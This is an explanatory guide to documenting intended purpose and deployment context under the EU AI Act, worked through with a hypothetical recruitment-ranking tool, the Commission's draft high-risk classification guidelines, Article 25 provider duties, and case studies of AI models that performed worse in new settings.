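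Suppose the draft statement describes the tool as one that "ranks applicants for interview", and someone in recruitment suggests "rejects unsuitable applicants" to save time. That change would considerably alter the work required under Articles 9 and 10, even though the software could compute the same scores and just reject everyone below a cutoff.

| | "Ranks applicants for interview" | "Rejects unsuitable applicants" |
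|---|---|---|
| Effect of the output | Sets the order in which recruiters read | Ends the application |
| Main risk | Good applicants end up far down the list, where recruiters may not reach them | Good applicants are out, with no recruiter having read their application |
| Foreseeable misuse | Recruiters treat a low rank as a rejection | Recruiters raise the cut-off when they are busy |
| Metric | Share of suitable applicants near the top of the list | Share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects, overall and for each group |
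| Data needed | Applications that recruiters have compared for the same kind of job | A definition of "unsuitable", and reliable judgements about applicants with low scores |

A hypothetical example shows why the metric matters. A vacancy attracts 200 applicants, of whom 60 are suitable, and the company has time for 30 interviews. Of the first 30 applicants on the tool's list, 27 (90%) are suitable. A perfect ranking would still leave 30 suitable people without an interview. The tool's ranking leaves 33, so three more suitable people miss out because of its errors.

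If the company uses the same scores to reject the bottom 100 applicants and 12 of them are suitable, the tool has wrongly rejected 12 of the 60 suitable applicants, or 20%. A perfect tool would have rejected none of the 60. The company could not learn this error rate from the 90% in the first test, or whether most of the 12 had foreign qualifications.

The data are a harder problem, because the company knows how the people it hired turned out but has no such record for those it turned away. Its files therefore cannot show whether past rejections were right. To test a tool that rejects people, the company would need experienced recruiters to read a random sample of low-scoring applications without seeing the scores. Even then, the test would measure the recruiters' judgement, not how the applicants would have done in the job.

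Automatic rejection would also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect people. The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues assumes that recruiters make the final decision, so a company that chose the second phrase could not rely on the toolkit's questions alone.

### A weak statement and a strong one

A first draft for the ranking tool might be: "The tool uses AI to help recruiters find the best candidates for operational jobs quickly and fairly." The table shows this sentence beside a fuller version, divided into nine elements.

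| Element | Weak statement | Strong statement |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Find the best candidates" | Ranks the applicants for one vacancy by how well their applications match the written requirements of the job |
| Decision supported | Missing | Which applicants a recruiter invites to interview; recruiters start at the top, so a low rank can mean no interview |
| Users | "Recruiters" | Members of the recruitment team who have completed training on the tool |
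| Persons affected | "Candidates" | Everyone who applies for these jobs, including 16- and 17-year-olds and people writing in a second language |
| Inputs | Missing | Answers on the standard form about licences, certificates, experience and availability; no names, photos, addresses or dates of birth |
| Outputs | Missing | A position on the list, a score from 0 to 100, and the three answers that affected the score most |
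| Conditions | "Operational jobs" | Warehouse and van driver vacancies with at least 50 applications; recruiters read the first 30 and 10 picked at random from the rest |
| Exclusions | Missing | Lorry driver and office jobs; automatic rejection; decisions on promotion, pay or dismissal |
| Foreseeable misuses | Missing | Reading only the top few applications; reusing old scores for a new vacancy; letting other software apply a cut-off |

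In the strong statement, the business acknowledges that a low rank can keep an applicant from getting an interview. The head of recruitment may be reluctant to write that down, but the risk analysis would miss the most likely harm if it were left out.

Recruiters must be able to meet the conditions. The company is building the tool because its recruiters cannot read every application closely, so they could not keep a promise to do so, even though it would look better to an inspector. The ten random applications are a compromise, and they also give the developers some evidence about applicants the tool ranks low.

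Foreseeable misuses fall outside the intended purpose by definition, but they belong on the same page because they show readers where the purpose ends. The software also needs to help enforce any exclusion. Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to use controls, information and training for the rest. If the tool's menu includes an excluded option such as "office jobs", the company should remove it, not just tell recruiters to ignore it.

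A precise statement goes out of date sooner than a vague one. But a company that writes "operational jobs" so that it can add lorry drivers later without reopening the file would have to test the tool on lorry drivers now, because the wording already includes them. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The company would therefore do better to keep the wording precise and describe the later addition of lorry drivers in the file, together with the data and test results it would need first.

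### What studies of AI documentation have found

Most of the evidence on how developers describe intended uses comes from model cards, short documents that accompany an AI model and describe its uses, data and performance. Google researchers proposed the format in 2019. Model cards became the standard way to document a model, but nobody systematically studied what they contained until *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed about 32,000 of them.

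*Building Trust* (2024) argued that the "Intended Use" section of model cards covers who will use a model and for what, but not how, and called for more detail on what is out of scope. *Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) checked whether seven documentation methods, including model cards, covered the information needed to judge a system's risk level under the Act. Some covered intended use, but in very broad terms. None covered the type of product or whether the system was a safety component, which matter for products under Annex I.

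*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and graded each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. The cards used 947 different section names. Information on usage appeared under 97 of them, compared with 52 for evaluation and 38 for training.

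Engineers may document architecture better than out-of-scope uses because they know it better, but the study does not test that explanation. Developers of a general model may also have little idea what others will do with it. The figures therefore cannot be used to predict how well providers will describe high-risk systems, which have a defined use that providers must by law describe from December 2027. Judging by these figures, though, a company building on someone else's model is unlikely to find a usable list of exclusions in the model card. The variety of section names is a smaller problem, but it could make it harder for compliance staff in a company with several AI systems to compare the statements. Using the same nine headings for every system would avoid this.

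### Templates

Use case cards, a template from Hupont and colleagues, come closest to a form for the business owner. They grew out of *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (Hupont and Gómez, 2022). Use cases in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing software, show who does what with a system and leave out the algorithms. The 2022 version needed few changes to fit the Act. It renamed "scope" as intended purpose, "primary actor" as user, "stakeholders and interests" as target persons and "open issues" as misuses, and it added a field for the area of application.

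The 2024 card has two parts, a table to fill in and a diagram of how people interact with the system. Its creators designed it with policy experts from the European Commission before the Act's text was final, then had 11 experts, all with a reasonable knowledge of the Act, assess finished examples. The study therefore shows that informed readers could work with a completed card, but not that a head of recruitment could fill in a blank one. The first meeting with the tool's developers could still usefully begin with a diagram that has arrows from the tool to the recruiter and from the recruiter to the applicant. If someone has to add an arrow because the tool rejects applicants without the recruiter, the statement needs review.

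In *AI Cards*, Golpayegani and colleagues (2024) offer a broader summary of a system's use and risks, with one version for people and a machine-readable one. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) consider both kinds of card too general for the full technical documentation. In *TechOps*, they instead propose three open-source templates, for data, models and applications, which refer to one another to avoid repetition. They tried the application template on a system that monitors safety on construction sites.

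In *TechOps*, the application team describes the intended use, the limitations and how users interact with the system. Lucaj and colleagues recommend leaving each completed version of a document unchanged, so that people can later reconstruct the state of the system at any time. The logistics company would therefore save a new, dated version of the statement whenever it changes, and keep the old ones.

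The company can use more than one template. The head of recruitment could start with a use case card, use it to write the nine elements, and pass them to the developers for the application template. Compliance staff could then use the recruitment toolkit's questions to look for gaps. Answering all 488 questions would take a long time, and Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the toolkit empirically. Staff could therefore reasonably begin with the questions on intended use, test data and the features that supposedly predict job performance.

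## How the stated purpose decides who owes what

The stated purpose determines whether the high-risk duties apply to a system. A later change of purpose can also move the provider's duties from one organisation to another, so a company that has only bought software can become a provider without writing any code.

### From a described use to high-risk status

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. For the logistics company's ranking tool, the check has five steps:

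1. Confirm that the tool is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The ranking tool does this. A spreadsheet that sorts applications by date does not.
2. Compare the stated purpose with the uses in Annex III. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, in particular targeted job advertisements, the analysis and filtering of applications, and the evaluation of candidates. A tool that "ranks applicants for interview" is on the list.
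3. Check whether one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) applies.
4. Check whether the tool profiles people. If it does, no exception is available.
5. If an exception remains, document the reasons and register the system before launch.

A system is not high-risk merely because it belongs to one of the eight broad areas in Annex III. For example, an assistant that answers new drivers' questions about training schedules belongs to the area of employment but plays no part in choosing whom to hire. In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission treats such onboarding tools as outside point 4(a) unless they affect access to work.

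The European Commission published that draft on 19 May 2026, although the Act had required guidelines by 2 February. The consultation ran until 23 July. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026. It had not appeared by early December. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the guidelines, although they are not binding, so a company that classifies a system differently should have its reasons on file.

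The ranking tool is clearly high-risk under the draft. The European Commission reads "evaluate candidates" broadly, to include any system that appreciably influences the decision. One of its examples is a matching tool that gives recruiters a list such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can overrule the list, but the tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decision.

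Human oversight does not take the tool out of the high-risk class either, because it does not change the tool's purpose. For classification, people's involvement matters only as evidence that one of the exceptions applies, for instance if a recruiter finishes an assessment before the system checks it for contradictions.

### The four exceptions

The exceptions are for Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions. A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to qualify. The table applies the Commission's draft to recruitment.

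| Exception in Article 6(3) | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Scheduling interviews; checking a professional licence against an official register | Scoring applications, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a recruiter's finished assessment | Proposing a substantially different assessment |
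| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Auditing past hiring decisions with anonymised data | Suggesting outcomes for current applicants |
| (d) A task that prepares an assessment | Converting file formats; sorting degrees into standard categories | Recommending or evaluating a particular applicant |

Once a system meets a condition, the European Commission does not ask for a separate assessment of its risk. However, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly, in light of the rule that the system must not materially influence the outcome. A provider therefore still has to consider influence, even if its system seems to fit the wording of an exception.

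Small differences in who does what can change whether a system is high-risk. In one of the Commission's examples, a system writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications that a human recruiter has already defined. It is exempt because the recruiter has made the choices that matter. If the system works out which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job. At the logistics company, the head of recruitment would have to explain who defines the qualifications in practice, as the software team may see only a text box that someone fills in.

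Another example is a system that organises CV information in a database for recruiters to search. The draft describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites point (d), the exception for preparatory tasks. Until the Commission corrects this, a company that relies on the example should explain why its system meets the condition it claims.

#### Profiling

A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without predicting or judging anything about them.

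The ranking tool uses applicants' licences, certificates and experience to judge how well they fit a job, which is almost certainly profiling. The company therefore cannot claim that the tool only prepares the recruiters' work, however little weight the recruiters give its scores.

Profiling can also concern the company's own staff. An audit of past hiring decisions may be exempt under point (c), but the European Commission gives an example where the exception does not apply because the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. This is so even though the system does not evaluate any applicants. If the head of recruitment wants the audit to show "which recruiters are too strict", compliance staff need to know before the developers build it.

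#### Documenting and registering an exception

The provider assesses for itself whether an exception applies. Under Article 6(4), it must document the assessment before launch, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to authorities on request. The Commission's draft lists four things to put in it:

- the intended purpose;
- why the system falls within a use in Annex III;
- which exception applies, and why;
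- why the system does not profile people.

Suppose the logistics company builds a separate system to schedule interviews. The head of recruitment could write that it matches the calendars of recruiters and applicants, sends reminders and records requests, such as for a sign language interpreter. The assessment should also cover how the system allocates interview slots. If it offered them to applicants in order of rank until none were left, it would help decide who got an interview, and the exception would be hard to defend.

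If the exception holds, neither the provider nor the deployer has the high-risk duties of Chapter III, although data protection and equal-treatment law still apply. A company that buys an exempt system can check the system's entry in the database. Under Article 80, authorities can review the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

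### Linked components and agents

A company could try to divide a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. For example, the logistics company might use one component to extract licences and experience from application forms, another to score them, and a third to book interviews. The extraction component might be exempt on its own.

The European Commission would assess the linked components as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The extraction component would lose its exemption because it feeds the scores. The booking component could keep its exemption if it ran separately and worked only from a list of people recruiters had already chosen. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a limited carve-out for components that are "genuinely separable".

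The same approach applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software. If one agent reads applications, another compares them and a third drafts the invitations, the company has to classify the whole arrangement.

The draft is inconsistent about how broadly this applies. One paragraph treats linked agents as a single system only if their actions together serve a high-risk purpose, but another seems to deny the exceptions to any system in an agentic setup. The narrower version makes more sense, because under the broader one an interview scheduler could lose its exemption merely because an agent operated it.

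### Broad descriptions and disclaimers

Under the draft, a general-purpose AI system such as a chatbot can be high-risk even if its provider never mentions a high-risk use such as recruitment. The European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose if its materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit or exclude those uses. This would apply particularly where the system can perform such uses and people can reasonably be expected to try them.

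A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to prevent this. Suppose a chatbot's terms forbid its use in hiring, but the provider's website offers a template called "Shortlist candidates in seconds". The disclaimer fails because the website promotes the chatbot for hiring. To exclude hiring effectively, the provider would have to remove the template and state the same limit clearly in the terms, instructions and sales material.

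#### Is the Commission's reading too strict?

The law firm Osborne Clarke says in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exceptions may be narrower than many providers expect. Another firm, McCann FitzGerald, says in *Employment Spotlight* that they offer employers "limited relief".

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, makes a related argument about companies that use general-purpose systems. If a slight connection to a high-risk use were enough, many deployers would become providers, which could defeat the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. CERRE, a think tank on regulation, published the paper in a series supported by members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in who counts as a provider, although CERRE states that the views are the author's alone.

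Another objection is that the Act defines intended purpose separately from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Commission acknowledges this difference in its draft but still uses foreseeability to help decide what a provider intended. A provider that never considered recruitment could therefore be treated as having "intended" its chatbot to rank applicants.

The definition of intended purpose supports the Commission's position because it includes promotional material, and a provider that advertises a chatbot for "any task at work" has made a claim about its use. If providers could avoid high-risk status by not mentioning a use, they could sell to recruitment departments and leave recruitment out of their documents. The *Brain Products* ruling on the system for recording brain signals would be of little help to a provider that leaves a use unmentioned, because BioSemi had expressly stated that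 its product was not for diagnosis or treatment.

A strict reading of the exceptions also makes sense because providers apply them to their own products. Applicants cannot check the result and may not know that a system was involved. The draft still lists several recruitment tools as exempt, such as schedulers and systems that acknowledge applications, because they have little influence on who gets the job.

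For ranking tools, the Commission's reading follows closely from Annex III and the rule on profiling. It is less certain for general-purpose systems whose providers say nothing about high-risk uses, and the Court of Justice might not accept it. Chatbot providers will probably exclude those uses explicitly, because they could hardly test a chatbot for every use in Annex III. Customers who ignore the exclusions may then have to take on the provider's duties.

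### Three ways a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that that system becomes high-risk.

#### Putting a name on a high-risk system

If the logistics company buys a ranking tool, rebrands it and offers it to the small haulage firms that drive for it, the company becomes the provider, even if it has not changed the software. Its contract with the vendor can allocate the duties differently, so the company should settle this before rebranding the tool. It is less clear whether adding a company logo to the login page of a tool for its own recruiters would also make the company the provider.

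Article 25(3) has a similar rule for manufacturers of certain products covered by Annex I. For example, a lift manufacturer that sells a lift under its own name with a high-risk AI safety component inside is the provider of that component.

#### Substantially modifying a high-risk system

To count as a substantial modification, a change must be unforeseen in the initial conformity assessment and must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If the system remains high-risk, whoever made the change becomes its provider and must carry out a new conformity assessment.

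Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records. The department also adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. The purpose, data and functions have all changed, so this is very likely a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered these changes.

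Schnurr also describes smaller changes to the same system, which are harder to classify. The table's last column lists what would probably decide each case.

| Change | Why it is doubtful | What would probably decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies | It affects more people, but the use is still recruitment | Whether the assessed purpose was limited to entry-level jobs |
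| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Results may shift between demographic groups | Whether the assessment planned for retraining and set limits on the results |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and the cut-off in the vendor's settings | The code stays the same, but different people reach the shortlist | Whether the vendor assessed that range of settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying AI model | Accuracy may change significantly | Whether the vendor's assessment foresaw the replacement |

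In the last case the vendor makes the change, so the retailer does not become the provider. It still needs to know about the new model, because its recruiters may be relying on what they learned about the old one.

A provider can reduce later work by including likely changes in the first assessment, as with the planned addition of lorry drivers. For systems that continue to learn after launch, Article 43(4) exempts changes the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The logistics company could reasonably plan for yearly retraining, but it would have to decide beforehand how much the results may change before someone reviews them.

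When a modification requires a new assessment, the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules does not require the company to repeat tests or write new documents for unaffected aspects, according to Schnurr. If the logistics company added lorry drivers to its tool, for example, it could probably reuse its cybersecurity evidence.

Schnurr suggests that future guidance should also consider organisational changes, including changes to human oversight. The Act's definition covers only "a change to an AI system", so it is debatable whether halving the number of recruiters who check the ranking would count. The head of recruitment should still report such a cut to compliance staff, because the original risk assessment may have been based on more people checking.

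Connected systems cause another difficulty. In a hospital example from the same paper, one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also changes the numbers the second receives. The second system may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, and Article 25 does not make clear who should deal with the problem.

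#### Changing the purpose of another system

A company can also become a provider by changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk. In Schnurr's example, a company's own software sends a job description and a batch of CVs to a general-purpose AI system with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist. The company has not altered the general-purpose system but has given it a purpose listed in Annex III, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

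The position is less certain if the company merely gives all employees access to a chatbot. Schnurr describes HR staff who rank applicants themselves but use the chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. It is unclear whether this use is close enough to recruitment to change the chatbot's purpose. An agent with access to company software could start contributing to a high-risk decision without anyone having deployed it for that, so there may be no deliberate change of purpose. Schnurr argues that Article 25(1)(c) is not well suited to such cases.

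### A recruiter uses a chatbot to rank applicants

Suppose that in February 2028 the logistics company receives 80 applications for an office job. Its own ranking tool excludes office jobs. A recruiter pastes the CVs into the chatbot the company licensed for all office staff, asks it to rank the applicants against the job advertisement, and invites the top ten.

The use is listed in Annex III because the chatbot evaluates candidates, and no exception applies because it profiles them. It makes no difference that the recruiter reads the ranking before sending the invitations. The company's obligations then depend on how the chatbot's provider has described its product and whether the company has made ranking part of the chatbot's purpose.

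If the provider's materials promote the chatbot for recruitment, or place no limits on its use, the chatbot was already high-risk under the Commission's reading. Its provider should have met the high-risk requirements, and the logistics company is a deployer. This position is also difficult for the company, because the provider may never have treated the chatbot as high-risk and so may not have supplied suitable instructions for use or oversight features.

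Article 25(1)(c) covers a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". So if the chatbot's provider should have classified it as high-risk but did not, an authority might argue that the customer became the provider by using it for recruitment. The better reading is probably that a provider cannot pass on its duties by misclassifying the system, but the Act does not state this.

If the provider has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the recruiter is using the chatbot outside its intended purpose. An isolated use against company rules looks more like misuse than a new purpose, though the Act does not draw a precise line. The company would find it much harder to call the use isolated if the head of recruitment had approved it, or if the team shared a saved prompt called "rank applicants". In either case, the company would probably have changed the chatbot's purpose and become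 the provider of a high-risk system.

The company would then need risk management, test results, technical documentation and a conformity assessment before using the chatbot in this way. It would also have to register the system and keep performing the deployer's duties. It could not meet these requirements for a recruiter's ad hoc ranking request, so the practical answer is to stop using the chatbot for this purpose.

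A ban on using the chatbot to rank, score or recommend applicants would be a sensible start, but an unenforced ban has much the same weakness as a vendor's disclaimer. The head of recruitment also needs to give recruiters another way to handle 80 applications. Recruiters could use the chatbot only to put the CVs into a standard table, without comments on who looks suitable, or the company could extend its own ranking tool to office jobs after testing it for those jobs.

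If the recruiter had done this in December 2026, the high-risk duties would not yet have applied, but data protection law would still have applied, including to the decision to paste 80 people's CVs into a chatbot.

### What the original provider still owes

When a company becomes a provider under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. Under Article 25(2), the original provider must still cooperate closely with the new one and supply necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other help, especially for the conformity assessment. The new provider cannot expect full access, because Article 25(5) protects the original provider's intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets.

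The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This is fair to a provider that never wanted its product used in hiring. But a customer who ignores the exclusion takes on the provider's duties with no right under Article 25(2) to the information needed to perform them. The logistics company should therefore look for exclusions before it chooses a system to build on.

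The Commission's test for disclaimers covers whether a system is high-risk, but not whether its provider must cooperate with customers. Still, a disclaimer too weak to keep a chatbot out of the high-risk class should not free the provider from the duty to help. Otherwise a provider could advertise its chatbot for recruitment on its website, then refuse to help a customer who used it for that purpose.

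### Agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between a provider and its suppliers, including those that supply tools, services and processes as well as components. Recital 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, mentions suppliers involved in training, retraining, testing and integration. The logistics company may therefore need an agreement with a consultancy that tests its tool for bias, as well as with the company that supplies its AI model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, may recommend voluntary model contract terms.

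If the ranking tool uses a supplier's language model to interpret applicants' descriptions of their experience, the ranking could change suddenly when the supplier replaces the model. The agreement should give the company notice, access to the new version for testing and enough time on the old one to fill current vacancies. The head of recruitment can tell the developers how long that takes. A hiring round for 40 warehouse workers, for example, may take two months.

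A supplier whose licence forbids use in recruitment may refuse to sign. The company then has to find another supplier, preferably before the developers have built the tool around the first supplier's model.

### Guidelines on Article 25

In December 2025, MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission would develop guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* sets out the Commission's plans, which also include separate guidelines on substantial modification. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Commission had published either set.

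Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and points to existing guidance on medical device software, which combines examples with a flowchart. Such lists would help with retraining and changed settings, but less with the recruiter and the chatbot, because a general-purpose system that was never high-risk has no initial conformity assessment to compare the new use with.

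For now, the logistics company has to make these decisions itself and record them. For each change, it could note what changed, who changed it, whether the change was foreseen in the first assessment, and whether it affects the purpose or the test results. The developers can fill in most of this, but the head of recruitment has to confirm what the tool is now for.

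## Describing the deployment context and keeping it current

A tool's purpose can stay the same while its deployment context changes. Suppose the logistics company opens a warehouse in Poland in 2029 and uses its ranking tool to hire there. The statement of purpose still applies, because it covers warehouse and van driver vacancies without naming a country. But the new applicants write in Polish and hold Polish certificates, and the developers tested the tool only on applications from the company's home country. A description of the deployment context would reveal this problem if someone kept it up to date.

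### The presumed context and the actual one

A provider has to design for a setting it may never see. Three provisions, as they appear in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, deal with this:

- Article 9(5) requires the provider, when reducing risks, to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the "presumable context" of use.
- Article 10(4) requires data sets to reflect, as far as the intended purpose requires, the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting.
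- Article 13(3) requires the instructions for use to cover circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups and specifications for the input data.

Under Article 42, a system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting its intended setting. To rely on this presumption, the provider has to be able to show what that setting was, which gives it an incentive to document the setting.

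The deployer's provisions concern the actual setting in which the system is used. The duty in Article 26(4) to keep input data relevant and representative applies to the logistics company because it controls the data through the design of its application form. If the recruitment team shortens the form so that drivers can fill it in on their phones, the input data changes even though nobody has changed the tool.

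Article 27(1)(a) to (c) requires certain deployers to describe the process, the period and frequency of use, and the people affected. Other deployers have no general duty to write such a description, but in practice they still need one, because they can only tell whether they are following the instructions by comparing the provider's conditions with their own.

A company that is both provider and deployer would do better to describe the deployment context in two columns, one for the setting the developers tested for and one for the current setting. If it kept a single description, the first update would erase the evidence of what the tests covered.

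### Measured failures in a new setting

The best-known measurement of this problem comes from a test of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US supplier of medical records software, developed and sold the model, using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems to build it. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's records and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

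The Michigan team examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the probability that the model scores a random stay with sepsis above a random one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

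The change of hospital may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of figures used different definitions of sepsis. A later study by Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) is more informative because it compared nine hospitals in one network. The same measure ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, and the model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more coexisting illnesses. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and its definition of sepsis, and now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use.

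In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation in Amsterdam. The city had trained it on past investigations and found that it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the bias in tests. In a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city abandoned it. The bias may have shifted because the live applicants differed from the people the city had investigated before, though chance may also have contributed.

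The logistics company's data have a similar gap because they come from people who applied in earlier years, under earlier advertisements and forms. These cases show that an accuracy figure from a vendor, or from another of the company's own sites, is a poor substitute for a local test, though they don't show how much accuracy a recruitment tool would lose in a new setting.

### The facts to record

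The description should start with the step where the tool operates. Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted screening into five stages: extracting information from applications and job descriptions, converting it into numbers, scoring, shortlisting, and the final decision by recruiters. The head of recruitment can add what happens before and after these stages. For example, if recruiters open the list before the closing date, they may never see people who apply on the last day, however well the tool scores them.

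The description of the people affected should be more specific than "applicants". The company should record roughly how many are under 18, write in a second language, have foreign certificates or apply from inside the company, as far as it may lawfully collect this information. The description should also cover people who give up on the online form, although they will not appear in the tool's logs.

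The record should state how many users there are and describe their training, languages and experience with the tool. It should count everyone who sees the output as a user, including a depot manager who has no account but receives the ranked list by email.

Places and languages matter because the meaning of an answer can depend on them. A forklift certificate from one country may cover machines that need a separate certificate in another. "Available at weekends" has little relevance to a site that closes on Saturdays.

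The company needs to record its peak volume as well as its average. Suppose it has five open vacancies in a normal week and 20 in October, before the Christmas rush. The stated conditions require recruiters to read 40 applications for each vacancy, which makes 200 in a normal week and 800 a week in October. At six minutes each, that takes 20 hours and 80 hours. If ten recruiters have five hours a week each, they have 50 hours in total, enough to read only 25 applications per vacancy in October. The company would then be using the tool outside the stated conditions in its busiest month, and the yearly average would not show it.

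The software team knows the connected systems best. The application template by Lucaj and colleagues covers them with a list of dependencies, data flow diagrams and a description of error handling. The diagrams should extend beyond the tool. For example, if the applicant database cuts off long answers, the tool will score a shortened application, and nobody will see an error message.

The last item covers what happens when the tool is unavailable. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google (2020) studied an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand and found two problems that the laboratory tests of the model could not have revealed. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because of the lighting in the clinics. It also depended on the internet, and a two-hour outage on one screening day cut the number of patients screened from 200 to 100.

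*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into checks, such as whether redundant components keep a system running after a failure and whether the system can hand control to a person. A tool that ranks job applications hardly needs a backup data centre, since recruiters can wait a day. If the tool fails for a week in October, they will have to work without it, and the record should specify how. Reading applications in order of arrival would favour people who applied early, so a random order is fairer.

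### Fields in ISO/IEC 42005 and the NIST framework

Two voluntary frameworks have fields for much of this. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how AI systems affect people and society. The other is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its section on context, reproduced on NIST's *Map* page, covers intended purpose, users, laws and norms, and the settings in which people will use the system. NIST is revising the framework.

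The table compares them with Article 27. The ISO/IEC 42005 entries follow the headings in Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2025), an identical national edition.

| Fact | ISO/IEC 42005 | NIST framework | Article 27(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process step | Purpose and intended uses | Intended purpose and prospective settings | Description of the deployer's processes |
| People affected | Directly affected and other interested parties | Impacts on individuals, communities and society | Categories of people and groups |
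| Users | Part of intended use | Types of users and their expectations | No separate element |
| Places and languages | A field of its own | Settings, local laws and norms | Only as part of the "specific context" |
| Volumes and peaks | No heading of its own | Not named in the context field | Period and frequency of use |
| Connected systems | Complexity and constraints of the environment | Third-party data and systems, under governance | No separate element |
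| Unavailability | Effects of system failure | Contingency processes for high-risk third-party failures | Measures if a risk materialises |

ISO/IEC 42005 has the most detailed fields for the environment and is the only one of the three with a heading for languages. Only Article 27 expressly covers frequency, but a deployer could answer "daily" and leave out the October peak. The logistics company could use the ISO template and add volumes to it.

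According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the Act governs an AI system by its intended purpose, while the NIST framework governs how an organisation manages risk. NIST describes the suggestions in the framework's playbook as voluntary and not a checklist. ISO/IEC 42005 is also guidance, so completing the NIST or ISO fields does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

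Article 27 legally requires public bodies and private entities that provide public services to describe the deployment context. This requirement covers every use listed in Annex III except those in critical infrastructure. Other deployers must describe the context only for systems used to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

A private bank that scores loan applicants therefore needs an assessment. Its six elements could look like this:

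1. The process: the score goes to a loan officer, who decides on consumer loans of up to €20,000.
2. The period and frequency: the bank plans to use the system until 2031, for about 3,000 applications a month.
3. The people affected: applicants and co-borrowers, including young adults and recent immigrants with short credit histories.
4. The specific risks of harm: people with short histories may receive low scores although they could repay, and lose access to housing or transport as a result.
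5. Human oversight: how the bank carries out the measures in the instructions for use.
6. The response if a risk materialises: who can suspend the system, who reviews past refusals, and how applicants can complain.

In similar cases the bank may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

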